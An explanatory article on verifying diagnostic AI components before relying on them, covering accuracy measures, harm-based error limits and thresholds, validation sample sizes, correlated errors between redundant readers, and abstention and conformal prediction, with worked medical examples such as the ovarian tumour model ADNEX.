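# Verifying an AI component before relying on it in medical diagnosis and other high-stakes diagnostic systems

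## Diagnostic AI components and the measures of their accuracy

Diagnostic AI is software that estimates from data whether a particular condition is present, such as a bleed in the brain, a tumour in an ovary or a worn bearing in a jet engine. It learns the task from past examples with known answers instead of following rules written by a programmer. The trained model is usually one *component* of a larger diagnostic system that includes scanners, record systems, screens, staff and procedures. Verifying the component means collecting evidence, before anyone relies on it, that its errors are rare, visible and recoverable enough for its intended use.

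Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where there is a public record of such products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a list of those that contain AI. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026. The yearly number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and about three quarters of all the authorisations are in radiology. The list does not show how many hospitals use any of these products.

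### The main forms of component

The most common type of diagnostic AI component interprets an image or a signal. An *image classifier* takes the pixels of an X-ray, a scan or a tissue slide and returns a number for each condition it has learned to recognise; similar models analyse heart tracings. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* sorted 1,357 entries on the FDA's list by function and placed 57.5% of them in this group.

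Some AI is built into equipment that the hospital bought for other reasons. Alshahrani traced 399 of the 1,614 authorisations to imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, and noted that the AI may be less visible to users there than in standalone software. This AI may only clean up the image, but a later classifier receives the cleaned-up image as its input, so whoever installs the classifier has reason to know about the built-in AI.

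A *risk score* is a single number calculated from items in the electronic health record, such as age, laboratory results, vital signs and medication. It is often updated many times during a hospital stay. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives every adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

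A *language model* takes a text description of the case and writes a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. Some versions also choose which tests to order next. Language models are a type of generative AI, software that composes text or images. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI.

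### One case, from input to action

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running example. This model estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Suppose a woman is waiting for an operation on such a tumour. The clinic enters her age, a blood result and measurements from her ultrasound scan, and ADNEX returns a score of 14%, its estimate of the probability of cancer. The hospital has set the *threshold*, the score above which the system raises a flag, at the commonly recommended 10%, so the system flags her case. A surgeon sees the flag and decides between the extensive operation that suits a cancer and a more conservative one.

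With a threshold of 20%, the same woman with the same score would not have been flagged. Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement about harm. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. At 5% the limit is nineteen for every one, and at 40% it is three for every two. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced reasonable thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

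The component only produces a score. What happens to the patient depends on the rest of the system, which can fail even when the component is accurate. For example, ADNEX does not help the patient if a clerk enters the tumour's width in centimetres in a field meant for millimetres, or if the surgeon receives the flag after the operation.

An AI component can also be useful when many of its flags are wrong. Hospitals use AI to look for bleeding on CT scans of the head. According to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, only 49.6% to 60.8% of its flags are correct among unselected emergency patients. Such flags would be a poor basis for treatment, but they only move scans up the radiologist's queue. After a false flag, the radiologist spends a few minutes on a scan that could have waited. The radiologist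 reads the unflagged scans later and may catch bleeds that the AI missed. This arrangement works only if radiologists keep reading unflagged scans with full attention, which a test of the component alone cannot establish.

Studies that compare a model with doctors usually measure the component alone. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1, an OpenAI language model, and two senior physicians on real emergency-department records. Other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. According to the medical reference service epocrates, which summarised the version that *Science* published in April 2026, the model named a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases at triage, when the least information was available, against 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. In comments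 collected by the Science Media Centre, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release about decisions in the emergency room, because the model had given second opinions on paper and had not made decisions in real time or managed a patient.

### Builder and vendor

The *builder* assembles the diagnostic system and is responsible for it. It may be a device maker, a software firm or a hospital's own team. The *vendor* supplies the component. One company can fill both roles, but with language models, a device maker often builds on another firm's general-purpose model. MedTech Dive points out that the device maker may then find it hard to know how that model works. The model can affect when the device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running, according to the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical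 Device Oversight* (2026). The model's developer may also change it, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes, so the builder can end up responsible for changes it did not make.

Hospitals, doctors and outside experts disagree about who should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that in October 2026 groups representing hospitals and doctors were lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, said in MedTech Dive that hospitals should vet what they buy and vendors should supply products that continue to work well, which in Owens's experience does not always happen.

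### The measures

Every measure of accuracy compares the component's output with a *reference standard*, the best available determination of whether the condition was present. For an ovarian tumour, this is the laboratory's examination of the tissue after surgery. Other fields have no standard this reliable. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews AI that detects inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root, where the reference may be only experts' reading of the same X-ray that the AI reads. The review mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against tissue examination, which means that it identified 27 of every 100 diseased teeth. A component that reproduced such labels perfectly would miss the other 73 and still be scored as perfectly accurate. Researchers following the field's reporting guidelines would not expose this fault, because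 they have to describe the reference standard but not say whether it was independent of the image under test.

Van Calster and colleagues scored ADNEX on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold the model flagged 578 women; 414 of them had cancer and 164 did not. It left 316 unflagged, of whom 296 had a benign tumour and 20 had cancer. Three measures come straight from these counts:

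- *Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the condition that the component flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the condition that it leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the condition: 414 of 578, or 72%.

People often mistake sensitivity for PPV. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Its sensitivity is about 86%, which is the share of men with the cancer who test positive. A man who tests positive needs the PPV, which is the probability that he has cancer given that result. Someone who mistakes the 86% for the PPV could wrongly conclude that he almost certainly has cancer.

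All three measures change with the threshold, but the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the component scores a randomly chosen case with the condition higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose two patients with a disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a sick patient with a healthy one, so the AUROC is 0.75. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91.

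The AUROC depends only on how cases are ranked, so it can miss a serious fault. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would be unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, and anyone following the model would advise against extensive surgery for all of them. Checking *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, would reveal the fault. Of the cases that a well-calibrated model puts at 20%, about 20% have the condition. ADNEX underestimated the number of cancers among the 894 women. Its probabilities add up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more. Some components do not produce probabilities. A score of 60 from the sepsis model, for example, does not mean a 60% risk.

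A language model that writes diagnoses in free text may produce neither a score nor a threshold, so its answers have to be graded differently. Brodeur and colleagues had physicians grade each list of diagnoses from zero to five and counted a four or a five as exact or very close. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, used another language model as the grader. They replayed 400 real chest-pain visits to an emergency department. The model under test started from the triage record, ordered tests one at a time and decided when to stop. The grader then compared its answer with the discharge diagnosis on a five-point scale. At first the grader's scores were 0.32 points too low on average, and the researchers cut that bias to 0.03 by adjusting its instructions using a clinician's ratings as the reference. A builder who uses such a score is relying on a second AI component,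 which also needs checking.

Wu and colleagues also counted dangerous misses, which are badly wrong answers among the 139 patients with a time-critical condition such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. They tested only ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest systems perform. But the comparison shows that a buyer who chooses a model by its average grade can end up with the more dangerous one. Among models working from text alone, the one with the best average grade, 3.33, missed 30.2% of the time-critical cases, while another with an average of 3.25 missed 24.5%.

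### Why "90% accurate" settles nothing

When a component with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity runs on 10,000 cases, the fraction of its flags that are correct depends on the *prevalence*, the share of those cases that have the condition.

| Prevalence | Cases with the condition | True alarms | Missed cases | False alarms | PPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
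| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% | 90% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% | 90% |

In the bottom row, 100 cases have the condition and the component flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 do not have it, and the component wrongly flags a tenth of those, which is 990. Staff therefore face 1,080 flags, of which 90 are right. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

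The component is 90% accurate in every row. In the bottom row, a program that never raised a flag would be 99% accurate but have no medical value. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* describes this problem for rare conditions generally.

For a rare condition, PPV depends mostly on specificity. At 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the PPV only from 8% to 9%, whereas raising specificity from 90% to 99% increases it to 48%. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* reports the same pattern for a model that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. On one dataset, the model detected only 58.3% of cases but had a specificity of 99.3%, which gives a PPV of 63% at 2% prevalence. On another dataset, its sensitivity was far higher, but its PPV at the same prevalence was only 53%.

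The same work casts doubt on the table's assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay constant as prevalence changes. On a third dataset, the heart-rhythm model had a sensitivity of 99.2% and a specificity of 89.7%. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures, and a builder could not tell from the figure alone which to expect for its own patients.

A PPV of 8% may be acceptable if a flag leads to a cheap second test, but it is intolerable if a flag leads to surgery. Van Calster and colleagues make the general point that good ranking and calibration cannot establish that a model should guide treatment, because neither reflects the harm that each kind of error does.

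A builder who has an accuracy figure still needs to know whether the component works on the cases this system will handle, how much error is acceptable, what happens when the component fails, and how far to trust the vendor's claim.

Several kinds of evidence can help verify a diagnostic AI component. Statistical methods use the number of errors in a test to calculate a limit on the error rate that the builder should expect. Vendor and regulatory documents record what the supplier tested and what an authority reviewed. External validation tests the finished model on data from places or periods not used in its development. In a silent trial, the component runs on live cases while staff cannot see its output. Stress tests use altered or unusually difficult inputs to find where it fails. Experiments with clinicians measure how their decisions change when they see its advice, including wrong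 advice. Trials in live care compare patient outcomes with and without it. Once the system is in service, monitoring data, update histories, recalls and incident reports record how it behaves over time.

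## Setting an error limit and testing whether a component meets it

### From harm to an error limit

A builder sets the *error tolerance*, the rate of a given kind of error that the whole system can accept, by working backwards from harm. Suppose an emergency department scans 10,000 patients a year for a condition that 1% of them have, so it sees 100 true cases. A miss can kill, and the department decides to accept at most one patient a year harmed by one. A radiologist later reads every unflagged scan and catches 80% of the component's misses in time. The yearly harm from misses is then:

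harmed patients = true cases × miss rate × (1 − share of misses caught later)

At a miss rate of 5%, the component misses five of every 100 cases. The radiologist catches four of those five and one patient comes to harm, which is the most allowed, so 5% is the limit. If the radiologist caught only half of the misses, the limit would fall to 2%. With no later check, it would be 1%.

False alarms need a separate limit. If each one takes the radiologist 15 minutes and the department can spare 125 hours a year, it can handle 500 false alarms among the 9,900 patients without the condition. That is a false alarm rate of about 5%, or a specificity of about 95%. If a flag leads to treatment, the limit also depends on how many false alarms a second test catches before treatment begins.

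The share of misses caught later is the hardest of these numbers to establish. It depends on how well the radiologist reads the scans that the component missed, which may be harder than average.

Engineers of safety-critical software use the same method. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers derive a computer's required reliability from an analysis of the whole plant or aircraft, including how the rest of the system reacts when the computer fails. They add that a moderately reliable machine can still reduce risk where people often fail at the same job, with robotic surgery as a possible example. A builder should therefore also find out how often the current procedure misses the condition.

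If a component distinguishes several conditions, an average error rate can hide dangerous errors in a rare one. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested a method that turns an image classifier's output into an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. For a melanoma, they assigned a penalty of 10 to routine follow-up, 4 to referral to a dermatologist, 1 to a biopsy and 0 to the urgent pathway. They set a separate limit on the worst error, measured as the share of severe cases sent to routine follow-up. Five clinicians endorsed 1%, 2% and 5% as reference limits.

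### Choosing the threshold

The harms of the two errors also determine the threshold. Take a patient whose probability of having the condition is p. Flagging her does harm if she is healthy, so the expected harm is (1 − p) × the harm of a false alarm. Leaving her unflagged has an expected harm of p × the harm of a miss. The two are equal at:

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

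Above that probability, flagging does less harm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, because 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. The formula works only if the component's probabilities are well calibrated.

*Net benefit* uses the same ratio of harms to combine both kinds of error in one number:

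net benefit = true alarms ÷ n − (false alarms ÷ n) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, raised 414 true and 164 false alarms among 894 women. Its net benefit is 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443. Performing extensive surgery on all 894 women would treat all 434 cancers but also 460 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.428. The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional false alarms.

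The gain depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Compared with operating extensively on everyone, using ADNEX at a 10% threshold spared 296 women with benign tumours from extensive surgery but missed 20 cancers. That threshold treats one missed cancer as equal to nine unnecessary operations, so sparing 296 women offsets about 33 missed cancers, more than the 20 that were missed. For someone who considers a missed cancer 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, it offsets fewer than 16, so operating on everyone would be better than using the 10% threshold. That person should lower the threshold to 5% and count again.

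### How many error-free cases are enough

Both calculations treat the component's error rates as known, but a test only estimates them. If a component misses 1% of diseased cases, the chance that it catches all of n such cases is 0.99ⁿ. For 100 cases that is 37%, so finding no misses in 100 diseased cases is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. The chance first falls below 5% at 299 cases.

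Under the *rule of three*, after n cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases would be less than 5%. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications.

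Only patients who have the disease count towards the miss rate, so for a rare condition the builder needs to test far more patients than the number the rule gives. Every miss during the test also raises the number of patients needed.

| Miss rate to rule out | Diseased cases needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses | Patients needed at 1% prevalence, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 5,900 |
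| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 299,500 |

A good component can fail the smallest test. One that misses 0.5% of cases, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a miss. A builder who expects a few misses should plan a larger test from the start, because extending the test after a miss weakens it. Suppose the builder passes a component that has no misses in 299 cases, but after a single miss continues to 473 cases and passes it if there are no more. A component with a true miss rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

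Small tests are also sensitive to the choice of formula. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) describes a system that assigns some cases to the AI and passes the rest on. The AI may handle a group of cases only if the lower bound on its accuracy for that group is at least 95%. The approximate formula requires 52 error-free cases, while the exact calculation requires 59. A single error in 60 cases leads to rejection. A more lenient version requires only 19 error-free cases, and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time would pass it by luck 38% of the time.

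Separate limits for subgroups are even more demanding. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) evaluates an AI that judges whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. The AI wrongly confirmed that it was safe to cut in 7 of 238 cases, which gives an upper bound of 5.5% on its error rate. In cases where experts disagreed, it made this error in 2 of 39, and the upper bound was 15.3%. Even if the true error rate in these cases had been 20%, the first step of the test would have had only a 38% chance of detecting a problem.

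Li and Yu's method made no serious errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a less common skin cancer. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of 6.9% on the serious error rate. But they were testing many candidate policies and several groups at once, and the more claims a builder tests, the more likely one is to pass by luck. Correcting for this raised the bound to 21.6%, so they refused to certify a rate below 5%. On chest X-rays, the chosen policy made serious errors in only 0.50% of severe test cases, but the corrected bound, calculated from 366 other severe cases, was 4.69%.

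Suppose a builder wants to show a miss rate below 1% in each of five patient groups, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing any of them. Testing each group at the 99% level requires 459 diseased cases per group with no misses, or 2,295 in all. At 1% prevalence, finding that many cases requires nearly 230,000 patients.

### Planning a validation study

A validation study usually also has to measure how well the component ranks cases and how accurate its probabilities are. For this, *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommended at least 100 cases with the condition and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) found that simulations gave more reliable sample sizes than such rules of thumb. The current guidance, *Evaluation of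 clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), gives a method for calculating the sample size for a particular model and population.

*P-POSSUM Falls Short* applies Riley's method to a planned model of complications after ovarian cancer surgery. One aim is a precise ratio of observed to expected cases. The number of patients needed for it is:

n = (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × SE²)

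SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. It must be about 0.051 for the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1 to be 0.2 wide. The formula gives 1,538 patients when 20% have the complication and 18,839 when 2% do. When 50% do, the study needs 416 patients, more than the formula gives, because estimating the AUROC then requires more patients than estimating the ratio.

A study of this kind can still be too small to establish a low miss rate. The 18,839 patients would include about 377 with the complication, and even a component that missed none of them would have an upper bound of 0.8% on its miss rate. A builder should therefore calculate the number of patients needed for each purpose and use the largest. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends Riley's formulas and adds the study's expected gain in net benefit as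 a consideration. These calculations are the same for AI as for older statistical models because the study tests a finished model.

### Why testing cannot show very low error rates

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates required in life-critical systems. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions, which is an average of ten billion hours to failure. A tester would expect to wait over a million years for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

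Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another calculation. If software has run for some period without failing and we know nothing else about it, it has an even chance of failing within the next period of the same length. By the same reasoning, after 300 diseased cases without a miss, there is about an even chance of a miss in the next 300, which the emergency department above would see in three years.

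Diagnostic components are easier to test because error tolerances are usually nearer 1% than one in a billion, and because a component can process stored cases much faster than they arrive in a clinic. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be tested to their standard in 1.32 years if each test took a tenth of a second. They also warned that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the software.

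Testing a diagnostic component requires a reference standard for every case, such as a tissue examination. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their earlier work still valid. They noted that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, so doubts about the testing apparatus and the source of the correct answers now mattered more. For example, if 1% of the labels in a set of 3,000 diseased cases are wrong, there are 30 labeling errors. A component at the 0.1% limit would miss only three cases, and nobody could tell these misses from labeling errors without first checking the labels.

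Readers had often thought the 1993 paper set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. Its authors denied this, saying that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. A hospital group could plausibly show a miss rate below 1% for a common condition, but it may never collect enough cases to do so for a rare subtype.

Repairing the component after a miss does not solve the problem. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini followed through repeated testing and fixing, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier clean results may no longer apply. If a vendor retrains the model after a miss, the builder should therefore plan to repeat the test.

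### Using earlier evidence to shorten the test

Builders usually know something about a component before they test it, such as how it was developed, how it performed elsewhere or how similar products turned out. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the test results, but they normally require a complete prior probability distribution for the unknown error rate, which few people could justify.

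*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01%. It then uses whichever distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a version for self-driving cars. After n cases without a failure, and ignoring a small technical floor on the error rate, the confidence that the true rate is no higher than a limit L is at least:

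C(1 − G)ⁿ ÷ [C(1 − G)ⁿ + (1 − C)(1 − L)ⁿ]

C is the prior confidence that the rate is no higher than a stricter goal G. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the goal is 0.01%. With 90% prior confidence that the rate meets the goal, the builder needs about 830 diseased cases without an error to be 95% confident that it meets the limit, instead of 3,000 without the prior. With 50% prior confidence, the builder needs about 3,270, which is more than without the prior. With 95% prior confidence, no testing is needed, so the conclusion rests entirely on the prior belief.

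That belief is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all n past projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes without a failure. Here, a success would be a comparable component with a miss rate below 0.01%, and showing that for one component takes about 30,000 diseased cases without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

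*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposed taking the prior for a machine-learning component from verification of the network and other development work. This could help with faults that verification can detect, but it would not show that the network recognises a form of the disease absent from its training data.

A single failure can also undo the saving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extended the method to classifiers that can fail by false alarm or by miss. If an assessor's prior evidence leaves open the possibility that good classifiers never miss, one observed miss counts so heavily against the classifier that, in the worst case, no amount of further failure-free testing restores confidence. If the assessor has evidence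 that even good classifiers sometimes make both errors, confidence can recover, but only after much more testing. The method can also give far too optimistic a result when the records don't show the type of each failure, so builders should record misses and false alarms separately.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is better to give a best estimate than a deliberately cautious one, because cautious bounds can distort later calculations. For instance, a component tested on 300 cases without an error has an upper bound of 1% on its error rate, and one tested on 3,000 has a bound of 0.1%. A builder who used those bounds as estimates would always choose the second, even with good evidence that the first was better. Best estimates are therefore suited to comparing components, while a conservative bound is suited to checking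 that the chosen one meets its limit.

### Why a second reader helps less than expected

Redundancy is another way to meet a strict limit. Two readers, human or machine, examine every case, and the system flags a case if either reader does. If each reader misses 10% of diseased cases and their errors are independent, the system misses only 1%.

Now suppose that both readers always miss the same 5% of diseased cases, perhaps because the lesion is barely visible. To miss 10% overall, each reader must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. If those errors are independent, both readers miss another 0.053 × 0.053 × 95%, or about 0.3%, of all diseased cases. Adding the 5% gives a joint miss rate of about 5.3%, more than five times what it would be if all their errors were independent. The second reader catches only 47% of the first reader's misses, although it detects 90% of diseased cases overall.

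The best-known test of independence comes from software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

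The programs were individually very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared faults came from the same mistake in geometry. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line.

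Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, though experts disagree on how much.

Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose the correct answer.

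These were not diagnostic tests. When two readers give a yes-or-no flag and both are wrong, they always agree, so the builder needs to know how often both miss the same case, rather than how often their wrong answers match. Measuring this requires running both on the same diseased cases and counting joint misses. Showing a joint miss rate below 1% takes about 300 diseased cases without a joint miss, the same number a single component would need without a miss. The builder also needs to count false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients and their errors are independent, 19% of healthy patients will be flagged by at least one reader.

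### When test cases differ from future cases

Every calculation here assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the component will process in use. The bounds on error rates also assume that the cases are independent, that the reference standard is correct, and that neither the component nor its threshold changes after the test. If any of these assumptions is false, a larger sample does not correct the problem.

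If the test contains the right kinds of case in the wrong proportions, the builder can reweight the results, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. Suppose a vendor tested a component on 900 diseased patients scanned on fixed machines and 100 scanned on portable ones. The component missed 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, or 1.9% overall. In a hospital where 40% of diseased patients have portable scans, the expected miss rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%. That estimate relies heavily on only 100 portable scans, and reweighting cannot help with kinds of case the test left out.

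Dependence between cases is harder to correct. Three hundred scans taken on one machine at one hospital during a quiet month provide less evidence than 300 from many places. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who was not certain that successive cases were independent. As results without failures accumulated, the assessor's worst-case confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failure can also mean that conditions were unusually easy.

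## Handling doubtful cases and component failures

In the emergency department example, the acceptable miss rate depended on how many of the component's misses a radiologist caught in time. The chance of catching a failure depends on how visible it is. Staff or software can notice a missing result after a crash, but a plausible wrong diagnosis looks like any other result.

### Six kinds of failure

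The table runs from failures that are easy to detect to those that are hard to detect.

| Failure | How the system can detect it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No output | A timer on every case, plus a known test case sent at regular intervals | The procedure staff used before the component |
| Late output | A deadline set by when staff must act | Staff go ahead without it; the result arrives marked as late |
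| Malformed output | Software that checks format, units and permitted values | One retry, then a person |
| Missing or poor input | Checks for blank fields, impossible values and bad images | A repeat measurement, or a person |
| Case outside the intended use | Rules on age, body part and scan type; a detector for unfamiliar inputs | A clinician, with no AI result on the screen |
| Confident wrong answer | Nothing reliable at the time; a later reading, another test or the patient's outcome | A check that takes place however confident the component is |

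A missing output can go unnoticed if the screen shows only positive flags, because a scan that never reached the component looks the same as one it classified as normal. The screen should therefore distinguish "not flagged" from "not analysed".

Format checks don't catch outputs that are valid but useless. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had language models either diagnose a patient, ask for one more piece of information or pass the case to a clinician. Their software accepted only diagnoses from a supplied list and actions allowed at the current stage. Every formal run finished without a formatting failure, but one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, asked for more information in half of the cases where it already had everything on file. A builder needs a rule for handling such requests so that cases don't stall waiting for information that isn't available.

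None of the first five checks catches a confident wrong answer, because it arrives on time, in the right format, and from a good image of an eligible patient. To recognise the error, someone needs the correct diagnosis, which the component was supposed to provide. A second model may miss the same cases, and staff are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement. The fallback therefore has to cover confident answers as well as doubtful ones. A radiologist can read every scan, or a clinician can check a random sample of the confident answers.

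### When a component should abstain

*Abstention* means that the component declines to answer and passes the case to another procedure. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces the idea to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing the case on costs c. If the likeliest diagnosis has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so Chow's rule is:

answer if p > 1 − c; otherwise abstain

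*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. At that value, the component answers "disease" when the probability of disease is above 80%, answers "no disease" when it is below 20%, and abstains in between.

In diagnosis, a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, which moves both limits. The 10% threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, implies that a missed cancer is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary extensive operation. Suppose a specialist's review does half as much harm as such an operation, counting the delay and the specialist's own mistakes. If p is the probability of cancer, flagging is better than review when (1 − p) × 1 < 0.5, or when p is above 50%. Leaving the case unflagged is better than review when p × 9 < 0.5, or when p is below about 5.6%. The woman with a score of 14%, who was flagged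 and sent straight to the surgeon under the simple threshold, would now see the specialist first.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities it uses are exactly right, which is impossible in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs badly when the probabilities are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A builder can also try several thresholds on test cases and count the errors that remain.

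Each threshold gives a different trade-off between *coverage*, the share of cases the component answers, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose a component is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. If it abstains on the 200 cases where it is least confident, and these include 70 of its errors, it answers 800 cases and gets 30 wrong, or 3.75%. If it also abstains on the next 200, which include 15 errors, the error rate falls to 2.5%, but staff have twice as many cases to review. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the first 200 cases include about 20 errors and the error rate stays at about 10%.

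An error rate for a component that can abstain means little without its coverage, the share of cases it answers. The builder should also ask for coverage among diseased cases, because a component that abstains on most early cancers can still have excellent sensitivity on the rest.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's scores into a list of possible diagnoses with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. It requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. With 499 calibration cases and a 10% error level, it works like this:

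1. Collect 499 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case by how badly the model did on it, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
3. Sort the scores and take the 450th smallest as the cut-off. The position comes from (499 + 1) × 0.9 = 450.
4. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis and list those at or below the cut-off.

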